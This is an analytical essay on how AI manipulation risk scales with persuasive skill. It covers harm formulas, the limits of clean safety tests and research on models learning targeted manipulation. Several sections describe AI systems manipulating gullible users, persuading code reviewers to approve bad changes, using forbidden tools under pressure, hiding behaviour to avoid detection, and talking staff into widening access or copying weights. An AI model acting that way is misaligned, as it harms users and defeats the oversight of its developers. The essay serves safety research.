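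An attempt rate puts a limit on harm only when it is zero. A model that never argues for a harmful position can't persuade anyone of it, however skilled the model is, at least until someone removes its safeguards. Above zero, the harm depends on how well the attempts work, which the benchmark doesn't measure. There is some evidence about this for one of the benchmark's six categories, conspiracy theories. FAR.AI's author page for Gordon Pennycook, who worked on the benchmark, lists a January 2026 study in which GPT-4o was as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it. No such experiment exists for violence and abuse, and there probably never will be one.

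How often a model changes minds is also a poor guide to how often it tries to manipulate people. In the policy experiments, Gemini changed minds at similar rates whether 9% or 30% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. A developer could therefore cut the rate of cues by two thirds and leave the model about as persuasive as before. That would still be worthwhile if manipulation is wrong in itself, but it might not prevent many bad decisions.

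Both rates also count all attempts equally, so a single exaggerated warning counts as much as a paragraph that makes someone doubt their own memory. A model could therefore become much better at each attempt without its measured rate changing. Kowal and colleagues tried to measure the strength of GPT-4o's attempts by asking the judge to identify the intensity that the prompt had requested. The judge was right 86% of the time when it only had to tell an attempt from no attempt, 58% with three levels of intensity, and 2% with a hundred.

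## What a constant manipulation rate costs as persuasive skill rises

A simple estimate of the harm a model does through manipulation is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times a \times s \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, $a$ is the share in which the model attempts manipulation, $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ is the average loss per success. The formula covers only outcome harm, although a failed attempt can still interfere with someone's reasoning.

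Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and attempts manipulation in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 a day. If 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs someone £50, the expected loss is £1,000 a day. If a later version tries equally often but succeeds 6% of the time, the expected loss is £3,000 a day. To get back to £1,000, the developer would have to cut the attempt rate to one in 30,000. If nothing else changes, harm rises in proportion to the success rate, and the attempt rate has to fall by the same factor to cancel the increase.

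The first part of this calculation is common in safety testing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by a measured failure rate to forecast how many failures a deployed model will produce. The forecast depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats it with three definitions, the narrowest including only harmful replies. Counts of manipulation also depend on the definition. If it includes selective use of true facts, the attempt rate goes up, but the average attempt probably does less damage. All the numbers in the formula therefore have to use the same definition of manipulation.

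The success rate also has to describe the people the model tries to manipulate, while experiments usually measure effects on a broad sample of volunteers. Suppose 10% of users are lonely or confused, and a model manipulates 1% of them and nobody else. Its overall attempt rate is 0.1%. If attempts would work on 20% of the vulnerable users and 2% of the others, a test on random volunteers would measure a success rate of 3.8%. Multiplying that by the attempt rate gives 3.8 successes per 100,000 conversations, but the true number is 20.

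### When harm rises faster than persuasive skill

Most persuasion experiments measure how far opinion moves, but the number of people who act can grow faster than that. If willingness to make a risky payment follows a bell curve, and only people at least two standard deviations above the average will pay, then 2.3% of people will pay. A persuader who raises everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation brings that to 6.7%, an increase of 4.4 percentage points. A shift of one full standard deviation adds 13.6 points. Doubling the shift about triples the harm because more people are near the middle of a bell curve, so each further step brings in more of them.

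When many people are already close to acting, however, doubling the shift less than doubles the harm. If half of them would pay without any persuasion, the same two shifts add 19 and 34 percentage points. Extra skill therefore increases harm by the largest proportion for requests that nearly everyone refuses today.

### Persuading three of five reviewers

Harm can also rise faster than skill when a decision needs several people. Suppose a company releases a change to its software only if at least three of five reviewers approve, and an AI system tries to talk them into approving a change they should reject. If it persuades each reviewer with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of winning over at least three is

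$$P = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The three terms are the chances of persuading exactly three, exactly four and all five. The table shows the result for three levels of skill, under this approval rule and two others. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Chance of persuading each reviewer | One approval needed | Three approvals needed | Five approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
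| 14% | 53% | 2.2% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3.1% |

When the system's success rate with each reviewer rises from 5% to 14%, a 2.8-fold increase, its chance of getting three approvals rises 19-fold. To keep the risk constant, the attempt rate would have to fall 19-fold, for example from one review in 1,000 to one in 19,000. If the success rate then rises from 14% to 50%, the chance of three approvals rises another 23-fold, so the attempt rate would have to fall to about 1/430 of its original value.

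When $p$ is small, the chance of three approvals is close to $10p^3$, so doubling $p$ makes it almost eight times larger. If all five approvals are required, the risk grows even faster with skill, but this rule is still the safest in every row. If only one is required, the risk grows more slowly than skill because the risk is already high.

Real reviewers may not be independent, because they may read the same misleading summary or follow the most senior person in the room. If all five always reach the same verdict, the chance of three approvals is 5%, 14% or 50%, depending on the skill level. Risk then rises only in proportion to skill, but at the lowest skill level it is 43 times as high as with independent reviewers. If the reviewers instead follow a leader in one case out of five and decide independently in the rest, the chance of approval rises fourfold between the first two skill levels,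 from 1.1% to 4.6%. In this example, agreement among reviewers makes risk grow less steeply with skill because it raises the risk at the lowest skill level.

The steps in the table are also large compared with the gains that researchers have measured. A persuasive effect of 14 percentage points is a change in opinion, not a 14% chance that someone complies, so comparing the two requires a model of how opinions turn into decisions. On the bell curve, raising compliance from 5% to 14% takes a shift of 0.56 standard deviations. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is about 17 points on the opinion scale, more than the average effect of AI systems in the experiments with expert persuaders. If growth in compute added 1.1 points a year, a shift that large would take about 15 years. This is only a rough check, because better training or prompting could be faster, and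 a reviewer judging code may be easier or harder to persuade than a volunteer discussing pensions. But it suggests that a 19-fold jump in risk between one model and the next would be unusual.

### How much manipulation a clean test can miss

If a developer needs a lower attempt rate to keep the risk level, it also has to be able to verify that rate. Suppose testers find no manipulation in $n$ conversations. If the true rate is $a$, the chance of this result is $(1-a)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is

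$$a_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 clean conversations, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 attempts a day. Lowering the bound 19-fold, to match the first step in the reviewer example, would take 19,000 clean conversations. Matching both steps would take about 430,000.

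Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a judge catches only half of all manipulative conversations, 1,000 conversations without an alarm are consistent with a manipulation rate of up to 0.6%. A judge can also raise false alarms. The one that Akbulut and colleagues used wrongly flagged nearly 5% of clean examples. At that rate, it would raise dozens of alarms in 1,000 replies from a model that never manipulates, and people would have to check them all.

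The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. If testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model manipulates, they have 50 independent observations instead of 1,000, and the bound rises to 6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks a harmful behaviour is equally likely to occur in 0.1% or 0.05% of replies. After 520 clean replies, the developer should still give the higher rate a probability of about 43%, because either rate would probably have produced a clean result. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same test cuts the probability of the higher one to about 7%. Clean tests are therefore quite good evidence against common manipulation but very poor evidence about rare manipulation. Testers would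 need about 46,000 clean replies to make a rate of 0.01% ten times less likely relative to a rate of 0.005%.

A more discriminating test is an alternative to a larger one. Kaur calculates that if a dangerous model would fail a particular test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean run divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. For manipulation, such a test might put the model in situations where using guilt or false urgency would clearly help it reach a goal, instead of sampling everyday requests. But the calculation requires the failure rates of safe and dangerous models, which nobody has established for manipulation.

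Another approach is to estimate how likely a behaviour is even when it has not yet appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful reply, including prompts whose typical reply was harmless. If the probability for the $i$th prompt is $p_i$, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts leads to a harmful reply is

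$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A few prompts usually account for much of the risk, so the team used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to estimate the highest probability in a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

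That accuracy is useful for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error could hide most of a 19-fold change like the one in the reviewer example. The method also depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Manipulation may be harder to forecast than chemical instructions, because it can build up over many turns and often has no keyword to search for.

### Arguments that risk rises with capability

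The formula holds the attempt rate constant to isolate the effect of skill, but several of its terms may rise together. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three causes. More capable systems may be more likely to become misaligned, here meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. People will also use them more and give them more access and less supervision. Finally, a more capable misaligned system can do more damage. In the formula, the first cause raises $a$, the second raises $N$ and $L$, and the third raises $s$ and $L$. If all four terms doubled, expected harm would be 16 times higher.

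The post roughly estimates the danger from systems whose developer takes no special precautions against misalignment. For systems that triple the speed of AI research, the risk is as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. This rises to about 5% for systems that make research ten times faster and 25% for systems that can just about automate it completely. Redwood Research calls the numbers very uncertain. They cover every route to a takeover, and the tendency to misbehave rises along with capability, so the 20-fold increase between the first two levels is weak evidence of how persuasive skill affects risk at a constant attempt rate. The post's separation of three causes is more useful here than its figures, because a developer that finds no increase in misalignment has dealt with only one of them.

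Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview did better than its predecessor on nearly every measure of behaviour, and deceptive behaviour fell by more than half. Yet Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The card compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on much more dangerous climbs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model estimates separately how likely it is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

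If the attempt rate halves, expected harm still rises when the product of the other three terms more than doubles. Anthropic did not publish the figures outsiders would need to check whether this happened. Its main worry was reckless action on computers, where the model's hacking skill mattered most, and it considered the risk of manipulation much reduced because few people had access to the model. The case supports the general logic, but it is not evidence that persuasive skill has grown faster than behaviour has improved.

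In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes treats persuasion as a danger partly separate from that of an AI system seeking power for itself. Companies, governments and ideological movements may build persuasive systems on purpose. Even developers with no such aim may train models on customers' approval, which favours telling people what they want to hear. In both cases, influencing people is part of the system's routine work, so its attempt rate could be high from the start. Barnes fears that movements would then hold on to their members more firmly and pass on their beliefs more exactly, leaving society less able to correct its mistakes.

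Barnes defined three levels of AI persuasion that might worry us. The most extreme is a system that, after one open-ended conversation, has an even chance of becoming the source a person trusts most for the next few days, even if the person knows it might lie. The second is a companion that influences someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. The third is an assistant so reliable on everyday questions that people also believe it about things they can't check. Barnes estimated a 15% chance that the first would become feasible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-term strategic planning, and a 30% chance for each of the others. She called these "very made-up numbers" and judged the persuasion problem to be roughly a tenth as large as the standard danger of misaligned AI.

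Part of Barnes's case was that persuasion is cheap to train. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. However, she acknowledged that opinions reported immediately after a conversation are a poor guide to lasting belief.

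Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, thought that Barnes's post paid too much attention to exotic cases. In a comment on it, he described a world without persuasive companions, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of ordinary propaganda. He argued that ideologies with access to these tools would draw followers away from those without them and become more dogmatic. He set the scenario in 2026 but offered it as a model of the danger, and he called for data on the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda over time.

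A modest gain in skill could matter this much partly because ideas spread from person to person. If everyone who adopts an idea convinces an average of 0.8 others, each original convert leads to five converts in total, counting the first. If that average rises by one eighth, to 0.9, the total doubles to ten. This holds only if the persuasion carries over into what people later tell their friends, which the chatbot experiments did not measure.

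### Small and fading effects

Sceptics can reply that persuasion rarely changes much. Barnes herself collected evidence that political canvassing seemed to have little effect and that only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Studies that did find an effect of propaganda typically put it at one or two percentage points of the vote. She also argued that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short conversations with strangers. Later experiments weaken the claim that persuasion changes little, since AI systems moved opinions much more than professional canvassers did, but those experiments tested opinions on policies in which most people had little at stake.

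Small persuasive effects are most reassuring when one person makes a decision, can reconsider it, and would not lose much by getting it wrong. They are less reassuring in close contests. In a two-candidate election decided by one percentage point, moving slightly more than 0.5% of voters from one candidate to the other reverses the result. If 5% of voters talked to a persuasive chatbot, about one in ten of them would have to switch, which is a demanding target but not a landslide. Small effects also offer little comfort when a single success could cause extreme losses, as it would if one persuaded engineer could disable a safeguard.

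Manipulation does less harm if its effect fades before the person makes a decision. In the studies with expert persuaders, most of the effect on attitudes disappeared within months, so a single conversation long before an election should change few votes. But fading doesn't help someone who has already transferred money, revealed a password or approved a release.

Barnes had an answer even for slower decisions. A persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if it can bring the person back before the effect wears off. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives for a month. With monthly conversations, the total settles at

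$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16.7$$

points just after each conversation and 6.7 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which may be wrong: quiz takers became less responsive to Claude over repeated interactions. Fading is therefore a good reply about one-off campaign messages, and a doubtful one about assistants and companions that people consult every day.

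### Limited reach and rival persuaders

However persuasive a chatbot is, it can only persuade people who talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares chatbots with existing political campaign methods and concludes that the existing methods are much easier to scale. A campaign can buy advertisements that people see whether they want to or not, but it can't easily get millions of voters to talk to a chatbot. The paper therefore concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, but predicted that the risk would grow as more people used them.

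That argument is a good one for campaigns that have to find an audience, but it applies less to a company that already has one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day through channels such as assistants, companion apps and customer service. Most of those interactions involve no attempt to persuade, and the report found only limited evidence of how well AI persuasion works outside the laboratory. Still, if a widely used assistant did acquire a manipulative tendency, it would already have a large audience.

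Reach also matters little when few people make the decision. The system in the reviewer example needs only five conversations, and it may already work with all five people. Barnes considered personal interaction time the main limit on persuasion, because human persuaders have so little of it. An AI colleague that someone talks to all day removes that limit for the people whose decisions it might try to influence.

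Rival persuaders can also cancel much of each other's effect. If one campaign's chatbot moves voters by 12 points and its opponent's moves them back by 10, the net shift is 2 points. If both become a quarter more persuasive, the net shift is 2.5 points. Harm still rises in proportion to skill, but from a much lower level. This protection fails if only one side improves. With the first chatbot at 15 points and the second still at 10, the net shift is 5. Kokotajlo's worry about unequal access concerns this case. The protection also depends on people continuing to listen to both sides, and Barnes thought that fear of manipulation could drive them to avoid anything from outside their own group.

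Competition is most plausible as a safeguard in elections and public debates, where opponents know the argument is taking place and have time to answer. A person alone with a fraudulent investment adviser hears no opposing argument, and neither does a reviewer reading a private message. Even in an election, two rival campaigns might rent the same underlying model, and if that model had its own tendency to manipulate, neither campaign's chatbot would correct for it.

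### Whether more attempts lead to detection

Frequent manipulation should eventually attract attention, which gives developers a chance to stop it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of coming to the developer's notice, and the developer then ends the behaviour completely. The model will make an average of 100 attempts before that happens, whether it makes 100 a day or 100 a year. With a success rate of 5%, five of them will work. More generally,

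$$\text{expected harm before detection} = \frac{s \times L}{d}$$

where $d$ is the chance of detecting each attempt. The attempt rate has dropped out of the formula. A lower rate delays the harm, which has some value, but it delays detection equally.

Detection limits the damage from a common, crude tendency to manipulate. But skill can raise that limit, because a better manipulator may succeed more often and leave fewer people feeling that anything was wrong. If the success rate rises from 5% to 14% and the chance of detection per attempt falls from 1% to 0.5%, the expected number of successes before detection rises from 5 to 28. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that manipulation can be hard to detect. Developers may also need weeks to find and correct the cause, and the attempts continue in the meantime.

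Anthropic's risk assessment relies partly on detection. It argues that its earlier models lacked the skill to hide a coherent harmful goal across a huge number of conversations, so the absence of warning signs is evidence that they had no such goal. It acknowledges an exception, in which a model might decide that it must not risk being caught and therefore do nothing, or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because some attempt at concealment would probably have failed.

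Detection therefore protects well against harms that add up from many small successes, such as misleading sales advice, because the developer can act long before the total becomes large. It offers little protection when a single success can settle an irreversible decision. With a 1% chance of detection and a 2.2% chance of winning over three of five reviewers, an attempt is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be noticed.

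## Whether the manipulation rate stays constant

In the harm formula, the attempt rate and the success rate are separate numbers, so one can rise while the other stays constant. Whether this can happen in a real model depends on what "constant" means.

The tendency to manipulate could refer to the share of responses in which the model attempts manipulation, which the formula holds fixed and testers can count. It could refer to the model's goals, meaning the results its behaviour reliably works towards, such as users' approval. Or it could refer to a rule linking the model's behaviour to its circumstances, such as attempting manipulation whenever success is likely enough.

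A model's manipulation rate can change even if its goals don't. A model that seeks approval has no reason to manipulate when an honest answer pleases the user, so its rate depends on who is asking. The rate also depends on instructions. Given the same covert goal, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when its prompt asked for them. Even if the users and instructions stay the same, the rate can change while the model follows a constant rule.

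### How a fixed rule can produce more attempts

Imagine a model that behaves as if a successful manipulation were worth 3 points and a failed one cost 1 point, perhaps because the user may notice and complain. If $p$ is the chance of success, an attempt pays off on average when

$$3p - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 25\%$$

The table divides 10,000 conversations by how likely manipulation is to work. The newer model is twice as likely to succeed in every group.

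| Conversations | Chance of success, older model | Chance of success, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 90 | 15% | 30% |
| 900 | 6% | 12% |
| 9,000 | 1% | 2% |

The older model makes 10 attempts to manipulate, and 3 of them work. The newer one makes 100 attempts, and 33 work. Skill has doubled, but successful manipulation has increased elevenfold. If the share of conversations with an attempt had stayed constant, the number of successes would only have doubled, to 6.

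The size of the jump depends on how many conversations were just below the threshold. If a third model were 50% more skilled than the second, its chances would be 90%, 45%, 18% and 3%, and it would make no more attempts than the second. A stable rate across two models is therefore weak evidence about the next model's rate.

A fixed rule can also lead to fewer attempts at manipulation, because a more skilled model may be better at honest persuasion too. Suppose a model manipulates only when doing so raises its chance of success by at least 25 percentage points over an honest argument. It manipulates when honest arguments work 5% of the time and manipulation works 30% of the time, but stops if those figures rise to 50% and 60%. The rule depends on how much manipulation adds to the chance of success, and in the policy experiments with Gemini, asking for manipulative cues added little or nothing.

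### Training on users' approval

A model can behave this way without calculating anything, because training can reinforce manipulation only where it works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had it talk about personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics. Language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

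When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and it told travellers that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy conversations exploitable. These users rewarded the chatbot for endorsing harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on it. The other users seemed independent and did not reward such replies. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else appropriately. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not describe those users as gullible.

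This pattern is hard to see in an average rate. If the model manipulates only the exploitable 2% of users, its overall rate is at most 2%, and testers would need about 150 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one exploitable user. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth) may include no such users. On those benchmarks, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model.

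Attempts to prevent the behaviour were only partly successful. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination, so a test that counted only lies would have recorded an improvement.

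Williams and colleagues found similar problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But their users were simulated, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their results show what this kind of training can do if a small minority of people reward harmful replies, though not how many people would.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

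Targeting also requires some sign of who will respond well. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without such a sign. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%.

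They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were to blame in a dispute. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model endorsed about a third of these at-fault posters without naming any fault. That share stayed about the same after training with no validation-seekers, and rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training.

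The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart, but it had become more likely to endorse both. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong barely helped at-fault posters. Its endorsement rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model did learn to target validation-seekers. It endorsed them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

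Unwarranted reassurance is not always manipulation, but these results suggest that the same reward can produce either a general shift or a targeted one, depending on what information the model has about each person. An assistant that remembers past conversations has more of this information, which would make a targeted shift more likely.

Training on people's preferences may not be the main source of flattery in current models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterwards, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. However, that training used pairs of better and worse answers, so these models, unlike the one in the therapy conversations, could not learn to single out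 the people rating them.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

Training can also change a tendency that nobody meant to change. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points, or by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could make a model persuade people without being told to. They removed the instruction to persuade from FAR.AI's benchmark and had a language model judge whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still argued for each statement.

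The researchers first tried steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. Patterns associated with being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up changed the model's character but did not consistently increase its persuasion attempts. A pattern extracted from persuasion attempts did not consistently increase them either.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained one version of the model on malicious answers and another on arguments from Anthropic's earlier persuasion experiment, all on harmless topics. They removed the 280 deceptive arguments, leaving 1,014. The table gives the share of statements that each version argued for in its first reply.

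| Statements | Original model | After harmless arguments | After malicious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Removing human control over AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The evidence that harmless arguments led the model to promote conspiracy theories is fairly strong, at least for this model, but the evidence on clearly harmful acts is much weaker. Each category has 100 statements, so the increase was from none to four, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The 8-point rise for human control could also be chance. Chang and colleagues tested only one small model and did not check the judge's verdicts against human ones.

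The increase may have occurred because the training examples all took a side, which taught the model to take a side where it had previously given a balanced answer. It sometimes argued against a statement rather than for it, and the benchmark did not count those cases. This doesn't show that its arguments were manipulative. But if training a model to argue well also makes it argue more often, a developer can't assume that the attempt rate will stay constant as skill increases.

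Newer models may be harder to change in this way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how much harmful fine-tuning data altered the wider behaviour of eight models. The two newest models changed least, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, but there was no consistent trend across all eight.

### Giving a model a harmful tool that works

Testers can find out whether a low rate reflects restraint or a lack of ability by giving the model the ability and seeing what it does. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this for cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security, and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or gathers resources without permission. It paired each of 979 scenarios with each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to replace the model, for a total of 5,874 combinations.

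In each scenario, the model has a task and two simulated tools that can complete it. One is safe, and the other is harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the model is not to blame. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at least once.

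The table shows the scores for four of the 12 models. In the last column, the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, but the warnings about it were the same.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

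Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure but behaved very differently under it. Two models with the same measured rate can therefore have different underlying tendencies. Knowing the policy did not prevent violations. When asked, the models almost always said they were not allowed to use the tool.

The scores don't estimate how often models would misbehave in ordinary work, where the safe tool usually functions and managers don't send a dozen escalating messages. Sehwag and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.10 between a model's score and its general capability, and concluded that the two are largely unrelated. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the two could still be substantially related in either direction. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*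 (2025) compares smaller and larger models in two families, and the larger ones behaved worse in one and better in the other.

### What a persuasion version would need

*PropensityBench* uses a method suited to testing whether a constant rule would produce more manipulation as models become more skilled, though it does not cover persuasion. It gives the model a harmful tool that always works, so the results show what the model would do if it were highly skilled.

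A persuasion version would need a task that depends on someone else's decision, such as getting a customer to renew a subscription. The simulated customer would resist honest arguments and give in to manipulation, regardless of how well the model wrote. Experimenters could tell the model how likely manipulation was to work and vary that figure from 5% to 95%. If the model manipulated only above a certain figure, it would have something like the threshold in the earlier example, and its manipulation rate would probably rise with its skill. A comparison group in which honest arguments worked would show whether the model manipulated only when they failed.

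Scoring would be harder than in *PropensityBench*, where a model either calls the forbidden tool or does not. Manipulation occurs in the wording of a message, and judges often disagree about borderline cases. Experimenters could offer ready-made manipulative messages as tools, whose use would be easy to count, but this would miss tactics the model invents. The tools' names could also affect the result, as they did for o3.

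The model might behave differently if it recognised the test. A forum post, *cui bono chatgpt 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion*, describes a small experiment to check for this. It measures how often GPT-4o steers users towards choices that favour AI over safety in 20 research scenarios, and compares scenarios presented as tests with ones presented as real use.

### Lower rates and honest persuasion

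The manipulation rate need not rise with skill, because developers can train each new model to be less manipulative than the last. Kowal and colleagues argue that the near-zero rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on clearly harmful topics show that this is technically feasible, at least for open requests to persuade.

Newer models do not always improve, though. Kowal and colleagues had told Google about their 2025 results, and Google began working on the problem for future models. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro complied far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and over the preceding year the rate had risen and fallen across Gemini Pro releases with no overall trend. OpenAI has also had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering, which *Position* (2026) cites as evidence that the problem is not an edge case.

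A model may also become more persuasive without manipulating anyone. The information prompt was the most effective one in *Levers*, and earlier research cited in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that language models appeal to logic more often than human persuaders do. If accurate information is the most effective method, training a model to persuade should encourage it to inform people, and guilt or false urgency would add little.

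This works best when the facts support the model's side. A model promoting a worthless supplement has few accurate reasons to offer. The simulated prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues invented evidence when their reward depended on changing the juror's mind. How often a skilled model manipulates may therefore depend partly on how often people ask it to argue for positions the facts don't support.

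## Whether today's persuasion results limit future models

If models may manipulate more often as they get better at it, a low manipulation rate today is weak evidence about their successors. A developer can instead argue that the model would fail even if it tried. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) calls this an inability argument and applies it to AI companies that use their own models internally, where a model might talk an employee into widening its access or copying its parameters to an outside server. The paper argues that developers in 2025 could still rely on this argument, because models were probably not capable of attacks this advanced.

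Persuasion experiments can support an inability argument about future models only under demanding conditions. The researchers must have drawn out the full persuasive ability of the models they tested, the participants' situation must resemble the one people worry about, and the trend must continue in future models.

### What a passing result would look like

The most direct way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability is to test the dangerous act itself, or something close to it. Testers give the model a goal, such as obtaining a password, and count how often it succeeds with real people. As an example of a pass, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. This takes 4,603 attempts per task if the model never succeeds, because a model with a 0.1% success rate would have just under a 1% chance of failing every time.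 A single success would raise the requirement to about 6,600 attempts. At £12 an hour and 14 minutes per conversation, as in the experiments with expert persuaders, paying participants for 4,603 attempts would cost about £13,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

A success rate just under 0.1% may still be too high if the model can try often, since 1,000 independent attempts would give it about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An example of an acceptable risk elsewhere in the paper is a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model copies its own parameters out of the company. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would meet that target only if it made fewer than one attempt every thousand years. The developer would also need evidence that attempts are extremely rare or that other safeguards would stop them.

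Existing experiments fall far short of this kind of test. Dassanayake and colleagues write that nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people into disabling oversight or handing over sensitive data. The argument that AI systems can't change people's minds has already failed for opinions on public policy, where they turned 48% of initial opponents into supporters.

A developer can also argue indirectly that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires. The paper lists three: knowing its own situation, planning over many steps, and working out what other people believe and want. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this weaker than direct testing, because the list may be incomplete and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that plans badly but reads people well might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. They also recommend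 setting the highest acceptable skill level low enough to leave a buffer, since a model can gain new tools or further training after its release. They judged in 2025 that leading models struggled with long-term planning, so a developer would have to repeat that assessment for newer models.

### Whether researchers have used the best methods

A model's failed attempt to manipulate proves little if a better prompt or extra training would have made it succeed. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore suggest that testers use a version of the model without safety training, train it further to manipulate, or find prompts that defeat its safeguards.

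The large experiments with human listeners did much less than this. The models that faced debaters and canvassers had good instructions but no training in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues have kept most of those conversations private, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person's view changed could help someone train a persuasion model. In *Levers*, the training consisted of imitation and choosing between drafts.

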